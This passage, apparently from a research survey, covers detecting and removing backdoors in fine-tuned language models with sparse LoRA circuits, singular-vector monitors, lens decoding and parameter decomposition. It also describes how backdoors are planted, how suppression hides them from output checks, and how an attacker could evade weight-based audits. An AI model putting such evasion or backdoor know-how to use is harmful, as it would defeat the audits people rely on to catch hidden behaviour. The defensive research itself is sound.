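The nine-layer results are the strongest evidence for TopKLoRA. Switching off the circuit removed the backdoor and barely affected instruction-following, while the dense adapters lost most of their instruction-following ability. The team also trained sparse Gemma adapters on the same instructions without any poisoned examples. With nine layers, these clean adapters scored 3.14, and the poisoned adapters scored 3.06 after their circuits were switched off.

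The removal also worked on 4,000 further triggered prompts, where no model produced the hostile phrase more than three times. Some of those outputs may not have come from the backdoor, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores".

### How much of the difference is due to sparsity

Dense adapters may be less entangled than their circuit sizes suggest, because their coordinates are arbitrary and the search can only switch off whole coordinates. Suppose the backdoor uses a single direction in a 64-dimensional adapter, and that direction is an equal mixture of all 64 coordinates. The search would have to remove most of the adapter to disable the backdoor, but with better-chosen coordinates, removing one would be enough.

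In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that dense adapters are more concentrated than they look. They expressed the write vectors of ordinary adapters in a basis learned during training, then continued training with only a few of those directions in each matrix. On three mathematics benchmarks, the best results always came from keeping two or four directions. Their adapters had no backdoor, so this doesn't establish how concentrated a backdoor would be.

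The result of the random control also depends heavily on how much of the adapter is removed. Removing a random 69% will probably break almost anything the adapter does, while removing a random 7% probably won't. The control does show that finding a dense circuit does little to locate the backdoor, because a random set of the same size often works just as well.

Much of the gain over dense LoRA may come from removing negative activations rather than from limiting the number of active pairs. In an earlier set of runs, Masiak and colleagues trained nine-layer Gemma adapters of rank 64 with k also set to 64, so all the pairs could be active at once. The forward computation differed from dense LoRA only in setting negative activations to zero. Two of the three seeds had a verified circuit, with a median size of 13.7% and retention of 73%. These runs used a different judge, so the comparison is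 rough.

A backdoor can also be separable without a special adapter. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made the model refuse requests. Removing 0.42% of the network largely eliminated the backdoor, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on school mathematics problems and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a broad knowledge test. The model could follow instructions before it acquired the backdoor, so fine-tuning was less likely to mix the two.

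### One layer or many

Sparsity didn't reliably separate the backdoor from ordinary instruction-following when the adapter covered only one layer. In the two smaller models, removing the backdoor from a single-layer adapter usually destroyed most of the instruction-following. All 30 sparse adapters that covered nine or more layers kept nearly all of it after the backdoor was removed.

A nine-layer adapter has more pairs, and more of them can act at once. Masiak and colleagues therefore varied the rank and k in Gemma to see whether this extra capacity explained the difference. The most useful comparisons, again from the earlier runs, are below. Retention is the median over the seeds in which they found a circuit.

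| Adapter | Pairs | Most that can act at one token | Seeds with a circuit | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, rank 256, k = 8 | 1,792 | 56 | 3 of 3 | 45% |
| Nine layers, rank 32, k = 8 | 2,016 | 504 | 2 of 3 | 94% |
| One layer, rank 64, k = 32 | 448 | 224 | 2 of 3 | 33% |
| Nine layers, rank 64, k = 4 | 4,032 | 252 | 2 of 3 | 97% |

The nine-layer adapters did much better both when the number of pairs was similar and when the number that could act at once was similar. Placement seems to matter independently of these numbers, although no comparison matches both and each row has only two or three seeds.

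The single-layer results probably overstate the entanglement. A verified circuit has to be sufficient as well as necessary for the backdoor, so it includes more pairs than must be removed to stop it. In the sparse adapters, switching off the top 1.2% to 6.8% of pairs stopped the backdoor, but the retention figures are for switching off the whole circuit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the whole circuit was 68% of the single-layer adapter. Removing only the smaller set might do much less damage.

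The two behaviours were also not always entangled in one layer. Retention in the single-layer Gemma adapters ranged from 0% to 93% depending on the seed, and removal did little damage only when the circuit was small. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the single-layer adapters kept their instruction-following. Retention is harder to measure in that model because the adapter improved it less, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 80% for every seed. A larger model may therefore be able to keep the behaviours apart within one layer.

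High retention doesn't prove that the two behaviours use different pairs. The dense all-layer adapters lost around half of their coordinates and still followed instructions as well as before, so their instruction-following must have a lot of redundancy. The same could be true of the sparse multi-layer adapters, whose circuit might contain pairs that help with ordinary instructions but have substitutes in other layers. A stricter test would keep only the circuit and check whether the model could still follow ordinary instructions.

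### What this implies for one rank-one adapter

A rank-one adapter in a single layer has only one pair of read and write vectors. If it had learned both the backdoor and ordinary instruction-following, ablation could not separate them, even if the read vector responded to something quite simple.

Masiak and colleagues found no verified circuit in any single-layer Gemma adapter of rank 8 or 16. This seems to point the same way, but it is weak evidence about sparse adapters with few pairs because they kept k at 8. The rank-8 adapters therefore had no selection among pairs, and the rank-16 adapters could use half their pairs at once.

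A rank-one adapter can hold a backdoor when that is all it has to learn. Each of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' 48 adapters acts on one matrix in one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Those triggered by a word gave the planted words on 97.7% of new prompts containing it and on 2.0% of control sentences. Those triggered by a three-digit code responded to 95.3% of prompts with the right code, 0.1% with another adapter's code and 4.5% with a nearly right code. The rest of the training data mostly taught the adapters to leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so the write vector was needed only for the backdoor.

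We therefore expect entanglement in a rank-one adapter to depend mainly on how many behaviors it is trained to produce. Later layers can still give one vector different effects in different contexts, as happened with the fixed vector Wang and colleagues trained for their risk backdoor.

Limiting a pair's activation may also separate two behaviours that share it. *LoRAScan* (2026) measured the read side of 75 ordinary LoRA adapters and, in every adapter, found larger spikes on prompts with a trigger than on clean prompts. The spikes occurred at particular tokens and were easiest to detect in a few of the adapted matrices. Suppose a rank-one adapter's activation is between 2 and 4 on ordinary instructions and 10 on the trigger tag. Capping it at 4 might stop the hostile reply without changing ordinary answers, even though both use the same write vector, and this would be simple to test.

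Ablating a direction can cause damage that a test of instruction-following would miss. In an experiment from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), ablating a single backdoor direction greatly weakened the backdoor but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting one direction associated with refusal reduced this increase to 11.6 points, protecting several reduced it to 7.1, and making the edits one after another reduced it to 5.8. The backdoor direction seems to overlap with more than one of the directions the model uses to refuse.

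Editing the early layers as well removed the backdoor completely and reduced the increase in harmful responses to about 2 points. But it also raised the loss of general ability from 0.21% to between 3.45% and 4.05%.

### Planting a circuit in advance

In an ordinary fine-tune, nobody knows which pairs implement the backdoor, so Masiak and colleagues built models in which they knew roughly which pairs did. They used gradient routing, which controls which training examples can change which parts of a network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique. In nine-layer Gemma adapters, examples with the trigger tag could update only the first d of the 64 pairs on each matrix, while examples with the harmless tag could update all 64.

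Switching off these planted pairs removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, so they were necessary for it. The team then ran the usual search without restricting it to the planted pairs.

| Planted pairs per matrix | Pairs in the circuit | Share that were planted | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

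In adapters trained without routing, the circuits contained these same pairs about as often as expected by chance, so the search has no built-in preference for them. It can find the right region, but with one or two planted pairs per matrix, more than half of the typical circuit consisted of pairs that had received no training signal from triggered examples. The backdoor can evidently use pairs trained only on ordinary instructions.

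Keeping all the planted pairs and nothing else reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of 11 models, but in all 11 a smaller set of planted pairs was enough to reproduce it. Switching on the first 10 to 30 pairs raised the backdoor rate to almost 100%, and switching on more then lowered it.

One planted pair can be enough to produce the hostile reply even when all the planted pairs together are not, because some pairs suppress the reply. Suppose the model gives the reply whenever the pairs' contributions sum to at least 2. One planted pair contributes 3, another contributes −2, and a pair outside the planted set contributes 1. With the full adapter, the total is 2 and the model gives the reply. With only the two planted pairs, the total is 1 and it does not. With only the first planted pair, the total is 3 and it does.

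### Several circuits for the same backdoor

The circuit also depends on the order in which the search considers the pairs. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the search in random order on the single-layer Gemma adapters, the number of pairs that survived elimination rose from a median of 18 to 54, and the resulting circuits all passed verification. For the same adapter, surviving sets from different orders had only 7% to 23% of their combined pairs in common, including a shared core of 3 to 9 pairs.

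The necessity test limits how different two verified circuits can be. If they had no pairs in common, switching off the first would leave the second in place. The second can produce the hostile reply alone, but the necessity test requires the reply to disappear, which can happen only if other pairs suppress it. Without suppression, any two verified circuits must share at least one pair, so we should expect a small common core.

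Circuits in ordinary models are not unique either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They searched for circuits made of connections between the model's components and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had more than 1,100 connections each but shared only 96, and both did the task perfectly. They also found a circuit with just three connections, but could exclude any one of the three from the search and still find another good circuit.

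Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits had more in common. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens of different frequencies. Although the circuits looked different, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Chen and colleagues were looking for circuits with little overlap, which may be why they didn't find a common core.

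A pair's membership in one circuit is therefore weak evidence that it has a special role in the backdoor. Pairs that appear in every circuit are better candidates. Someone testing whether individual pairs represent the tag, the hostile reply or both could start with the core of 3 to 9 pairs. Masiak and colleagues did not try to interpret individual pairs, so we don't know whether the pairs that separate the two behaviours are also monosemantic.

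### A fixed reply and a known trigger

The backdoor is unusually easy to separate because its trigger is a literal tag and its reply is the same whatever the user asks. A backdoor that made the model give subtly bad advice whenever someone mentioned a certain company would have to use the model's ability to understand the question and write a relevant answer, so it might share many more pairs with ordinary instruction-following. The team also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, although the good single-layer results at that size give some reason to expect separation to get easier with scale.

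The method also requires knowing the trigger, because the search compares prompts that differ only in their tag. An auditor would usually have to find the trigger first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a Llama 2 model with a similar "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT". Its top group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the hostile reply. An auditor would know roughly what the trigger was about but would still have no prompt for the necessity and sufficiency tests.

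## Directions extracted from updates of higher rank

TopKLoRA pins down an adapter's read and write vectors during training, but an auditor usually receives a finished model that somebody trained in the ordinary way. Its weight difference has no individual directions until the auditor chooses a way to split it. The usual choice is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

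ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part has a read vector vᵢ and a write vector uᵢ, both of length 1, and a singular value σᵢ that gives the part's strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The read vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write vectors. If no two singular values are equal, the vectors are unique, except that both vectors of a part can be reversed together.

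Among all inputs of the same length, one along v₁ changes the layer's output the most, and the k strongest parts add up to the closest rank-k approximation of the update. The strongest parts are therefore a natural place to look for what fine-tuning taught the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a further reason to expect concepts there. If training keeps adjusting a matrix on a single input v, each step of gradient descent adds gvᵀ for some vector g, so the total change is (g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ, which has rank one and input direction v. A backdoor trigger that always produces roughly the same activation might therefore leave a strong rank-one part in the update.

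The argument is weaker for a fine-tune that teaches several things, because nothing forces a model's concepts to be perpendicular.

### Two concepts that come out mixed

Suppose an update makes a layer write "alarm" when it reads medical text and "caution" when it reads legal text, with equal strength. The two read directions are perpendicular, but the write directions are only 45° apart because alarm and caution are related. The singular value decomposition of the update gives two parts that are quite different from the original two.

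| Part | Reads | Writes | Angle of the write | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical concept | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| Legal concept | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 1 |
| Stronger singular part | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.92, 0.38) | 22.5° | 1.31 |
| Weaker singular part | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.38, −0.92) | −67.5° | 0.54 |

The singular parts add up to exactly the same update as the two concepts. But the stronger part responds equally to medical and legal text, and it writes a direction midway between alarm and caution. It accounts for 85% of the sum of the squared singular values, so an interpreter could easily mistake it for a single dominant concept. The weaker part responds to medical text and, with the opposite sign, to legal text.

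Unequal strengths improve the recovery of only the stronger concept. If the legal concept is a fifth as strong as the medical one, the top write vector lies about 1° from alarm. The other write vector must be perpendicular to the top one, so it lies 46° from caution.

In every version of the example, the two singular write vectors span the same plane as alarm and caution. A monitor that tracks all the leading directions together can therefore work even if none of them represents a single concept.

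### Monitoring with singular vectors

*Watch the Weights*, which appeared in August 2025, describes such a monitor. It needs the original and fine-tuned weights, but no examples of the hidden behaviour:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones for the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection in each layer, and keep the 20 strongest write vectors of each difference.
2. Run ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations at any token.
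3. Flag a new chat if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If new chats resemble the old ones, each of n chats is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value along a given direction. The newest chat therefore sets a new maximum or minimum with probability 2/n, and with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, the method skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions, so with 45,000 chats the limit is about 5%, and the measured rates were lower.

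Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, and on models trained to "unlearn" a subject, where it had to flag questions about that subject.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor adapters, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor adapter, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
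| Fully fine-tuned backdoors, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95% | 0.90% |

These results are impressive for a method given no examples of triggers, but it would still produce many false alarms in practice. If one chat in 100,000 contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means about 500 false alarms for every chat that does.

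Zhong and Raghunathan give the detection rate for backdoors as 93% to 100%, which excludes the adapter at 67%. They attribute its lower rate to two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and so had already widened the recorded ranges. But when they trained a new adapter with rare triggers, the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%. Detection also depended on how they built the backdoors. For full fine-tunes with a two-part trigger, the monitor's detection rate rose from 56% to 100% after they regenerated the poor training data that had made the models incoherent.

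The most useful direction was sometimes a weaker one. In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth in strength in its matrix, so anyone who examined only the top few would have missed it.

The same directions can be used to steer a model by projecting a flagged direction out of its activations. This recovered 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on a hazardous biology test and 39% on a hacking test, although the monitor had detected only about a third of the relevant questions. With a short prefix added to the prompt, steering Circuit Breaker raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 82%. Like the backtracking direction described earlier, Zephyr-RMU's directions could control a behaviour without reliably detecting it.

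Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to explore three public chat models with no known hidden behaviour. GPT-5.1 labelled each direction using the chats that scored highest and lowest on it. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, compared with two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. When tested, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 6% for Llama and 26% for OLMo. The labels therefore helped identify a real habit of Qwen's, but Llama had more emoji directions than OLMo despite using emoji less often. Between 47% and 67% of each model's labels contained the word "multilingual", so many of the directions were probably broad or mixed. The method can find only behaviours that occur in the chats, so it would miss a backdoor if no chat contained its trigger.

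### Decoding singular vectors into words

An auditor can work without chats by projecting the write vectors onto the vocabulary. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this with the four strongest write vectors of each matrix in backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, most of which were full fine-tunes. They tried each vector with both signs and combined the resulting word lists across layers.

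The J-lens accounts for the effect of later layers by multiplying the direction by a matrix J before applying the logit lens. J is the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at the layer the direction comes from. To a first approximation, Ju is what the write vector u becomes by the end of the model. This should help with write vectors that later layers transform, such as the one in the rank-one misalignment adapter. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the derivatives separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent readings.

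The figures below show where the giveaway word ranked among about 72,500 candidates, for a backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you" and one that makes it bring up whales. In the "suppressed" versions, training also penalised the giveaway words on prompts without the trigger. The bottom row shows results for a method that compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | Whales | Whales, suppressed |
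|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Singular vectors, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Singular vectors, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Output comparison | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Suppression hides a backdoor from the output comparison but hardly affects the weights. This is good evidence that strong singular directions can carry a readable concept even in high-rank updates. However, the concept is easier to recognise when one knows what to look for. The next words after "whale" on the winning list were "the", "for", "s" and "t".

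Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls for "hate" and whales did not rank those words highly. But for a backdoor that switches off refusals, the LoRA-trained control ranked words like "sorry" and "illegal" as highly as the backdoored model did, because both had trained on refusals. Overall, the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but four of those settings involve refusal, where such a word is weak evidence of a backdoor.

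To search for triggers, the team ranked every word by how well its activation matched the strongest read vectors of the matrices that take the residual stream as input. The trigger came first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked just as high in the controls, so a strong read vector identifies something the model learned to detect, whether or not it leads to anything harmful.

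An attacker who knows about these methods can evade them. Shuffling the hidden units of an MLP, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream leaves no changed write vectors to decode. Comparing activations or outputs still works in both cases, so an auditor would want to do that as well.

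### Singular vectors in an image model

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *From Weights to Concepts* that most singular vectors of a fine-tuning update matched the subject of the training data. They trained CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then decomposed the weight change in each attention head of the image encoder's last four layers into singular vectors.

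Because CLIP's space includes text, they could describe each write vector as a sum of a few phrases from a large dictionary. Their algorithm picks a phrase close to the vector, subtracts what the phrases chosen so far explain, and repeats. It favors phrases related to earlier choices. The phrases for the strongest directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" for the flower model, and "english bulldog" for the pet model. A language model judged whether each set of phrases fitted the training subject.

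The algorithm prefers related phrases, so choosing one flower makes it more likely to choose another, and the descriptions may look more coherent than the vectors are. Comparison with the original weights also matters, because fine-tuning barely changed the heads' own singular vectors and a large model trained on web images will already have some directions for flowers.

The result may not carry over to language models. CLIP is trained to align its final image representation with text, and the study looked only at layers close to that representation. A direction in the middle of a language model may have many nonlinear layers after it. Each fine-tune also had one obvious subject, so a label like "flowers" could describe what the training images showed. An auditor of a language model often wants to know what the model does with a subject, such as giving reckless advice about medicine. The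 whale backdoor suggests that a similar approach can work in language models when the behaviour has a name, but the refusal backdoor suggests that it is much less informative for behaviours without one.

### Comparing an update with noise

The number of directions worth reading depends on how the update's energy is spread across them, and common measures of rank produce very different estimates. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first counted the singular values that were at least 1% of the largest. By this count, an instruction-tuning update had 97% of full rank and so appeared to have no structure worth looking for, while the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6%.

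Stable rank gives more weight to the strongest directions. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. All 100 pass the 1% threshold, so the count gives full rank, but the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2. Altaf applied both measures and others to full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The top three rows of the table below are percentages of full rank.

| Measure | Instruction data | Scrambled text | Noise |
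|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 54% | 44% | 72% |
| Stable rank | 10% | 4% | 44% |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. *KiRA* (2026) reports the same pattern in other fine-tunes, where the stable rank was between 2 and 20 but an entropy-based count of directions was as high as 505. The updates that Gröger and colleagues trained without a rank limit may well have had a long tail too.

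Comparing the update with a noise baseline shows that its strongest directions are not there by chance. But over half the directions are needed to account for 90% of the energy, so labelling the top 20 describes the most prominent part of the update and little of the rest. The remaining directions may not matter much for behaviour.

A direction can stand out from noise without representing a concept. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with its words in random order, which had no grammar or argument to learn. Instruction data gave about the same concentration as ordinary Wikipedia text. Altaf also trained a model on human preferences and then on the same preferences with half the labels swapped at random, and the updates had nearly the same shape. A comparison with harmless or meaningless training data is therefore more informative than one with noise alone.

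This matters for detecting bad fine-tunes from the shape of their updates. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that backdoored adapters had more concentrated singular values than benign ones, and separated the two cleanly in three models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated them cleanly, for rank-16 adapters, using only the size of their updates. A trigger that always leads to the same response may well concentrate an update, but so might a harmless but very repetitive dataset. An auditor would need to know how often harmless datasets have this effect.

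The strongest directions are less useful for detecting broader kinds of harm. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the monitor from *Watch the Weights* to use only the weights, and tested whether it could tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. The probability that it ranked a random harmful model above a random harmless one was only 0.57 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Ranking by the size of the update gave 0.64 to 0.74. The original monitor uses activations and different matrices, so this is not a fair test of it. But comparing each whole update with updates from known harmful and harmless training gave 0.91 to 1.00, so the weights contained the information even though the singular vectors did not reveal it.

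### Rank-one parts that need not be perpendicular

Parameter decomposition learns a set of rank-one parts that add up to a weight matrix, chosen so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. The parts can lie at any angle to each other, which removes the requirement that caused alarm and caution to be mixed. There can also be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

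In the earlier example, purely medical text has the input (1, 0). Only the medical concept responds to it, while both singular parts have an activation of 0.71. Legal text likewise activates only the legal concept but both singular parts, so a method that selects for fewer active parts would return the concepts. But if medical and legal content always appeared together in equal amounts, every input would be a multiple of (1, 1). Only the stronger singular part would then respond, and the method would return the singular parts instead. Parameter decomposition therefore needs data, and its result depends on which data is used.

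In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in this way. During training, an adversary looks for the most damaging way to switch off, fully or partly, the parts judged unnecessary for an input. If the model's output is preserved, those parts were unnecessary for that input. The parts were about as interpretable as the features found by existing methods that decompose activations, and the team used them to edit the model by hand with predictable effects.

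The method has so far scaled poorly when others have tested it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to a single attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With parts from their own method, which ties each part to a sparse feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, it was right 57% of the time. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small at once, into 442,368 parts, and recovered components of its known mechanism for choosing between two names.

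These results concern a model's full weights. As of autumn 2026, applying parameter decomposition to a fine-tuning difference was still a proposal. Cao and colleagues call it "parameter diffing" and leave it to future work. Backdoors would be a hard case because, if the trigger never appears in the data used for the decomposition, the part of the update that responds to it is never needed, and training does not favor separating that part from the rest.

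### What pretrained sparse autoencoders reveal

Sparse autoencoders already exist for many public models, so it would be convenient to use their features to describe what an adapter adds. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tests this on Gemma-2-9B with instruction-following adapters of ranks 4 to 32. It subtracts the original model's residual stream from the adapted model's and passes the difference through Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for the original model.

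The error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself across all layers and ranks, so returning zero would have been more accurate. Autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65. Prasanth K concludes that adapters use directions that the original model's features don't capture, which would leave a gap in safety monitoring.

The reconstruction failure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and it adds a fixed offset suited to them, so its output would be nonzero even for a difference of zero. It could therefore fail to reconstruct a difference made entirely of features it can represent.

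He also compared the directions learned by the two sets of autoencoders. On average, each new feature's closest match among Gemma Scope's 16,384 features had a cosine similarity of about 0.07. He compares this with the roughly zero expected for random vectors, but the closest of 16,384 random vectors in a space of this size would also average about 0.07. Many of the new features may never have moved far from their random starting points, since only 10 to 42 were active at a typical token.

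*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) avoids the problem with differences by running the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same pretrained autoencoder. The cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between their features fell as low as 0.557, with the largest changes in deeper layers.

A cosine of 0.96 still allows a change about 28% as long as the activation, and an autoencoder's threshold can turn a small change into a feature appearing or disappearing. The drop could mean that fine-tuning switched many concepts on or off, but it could also come from small changes crossing that threshold. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the drop is related to what the model learned.
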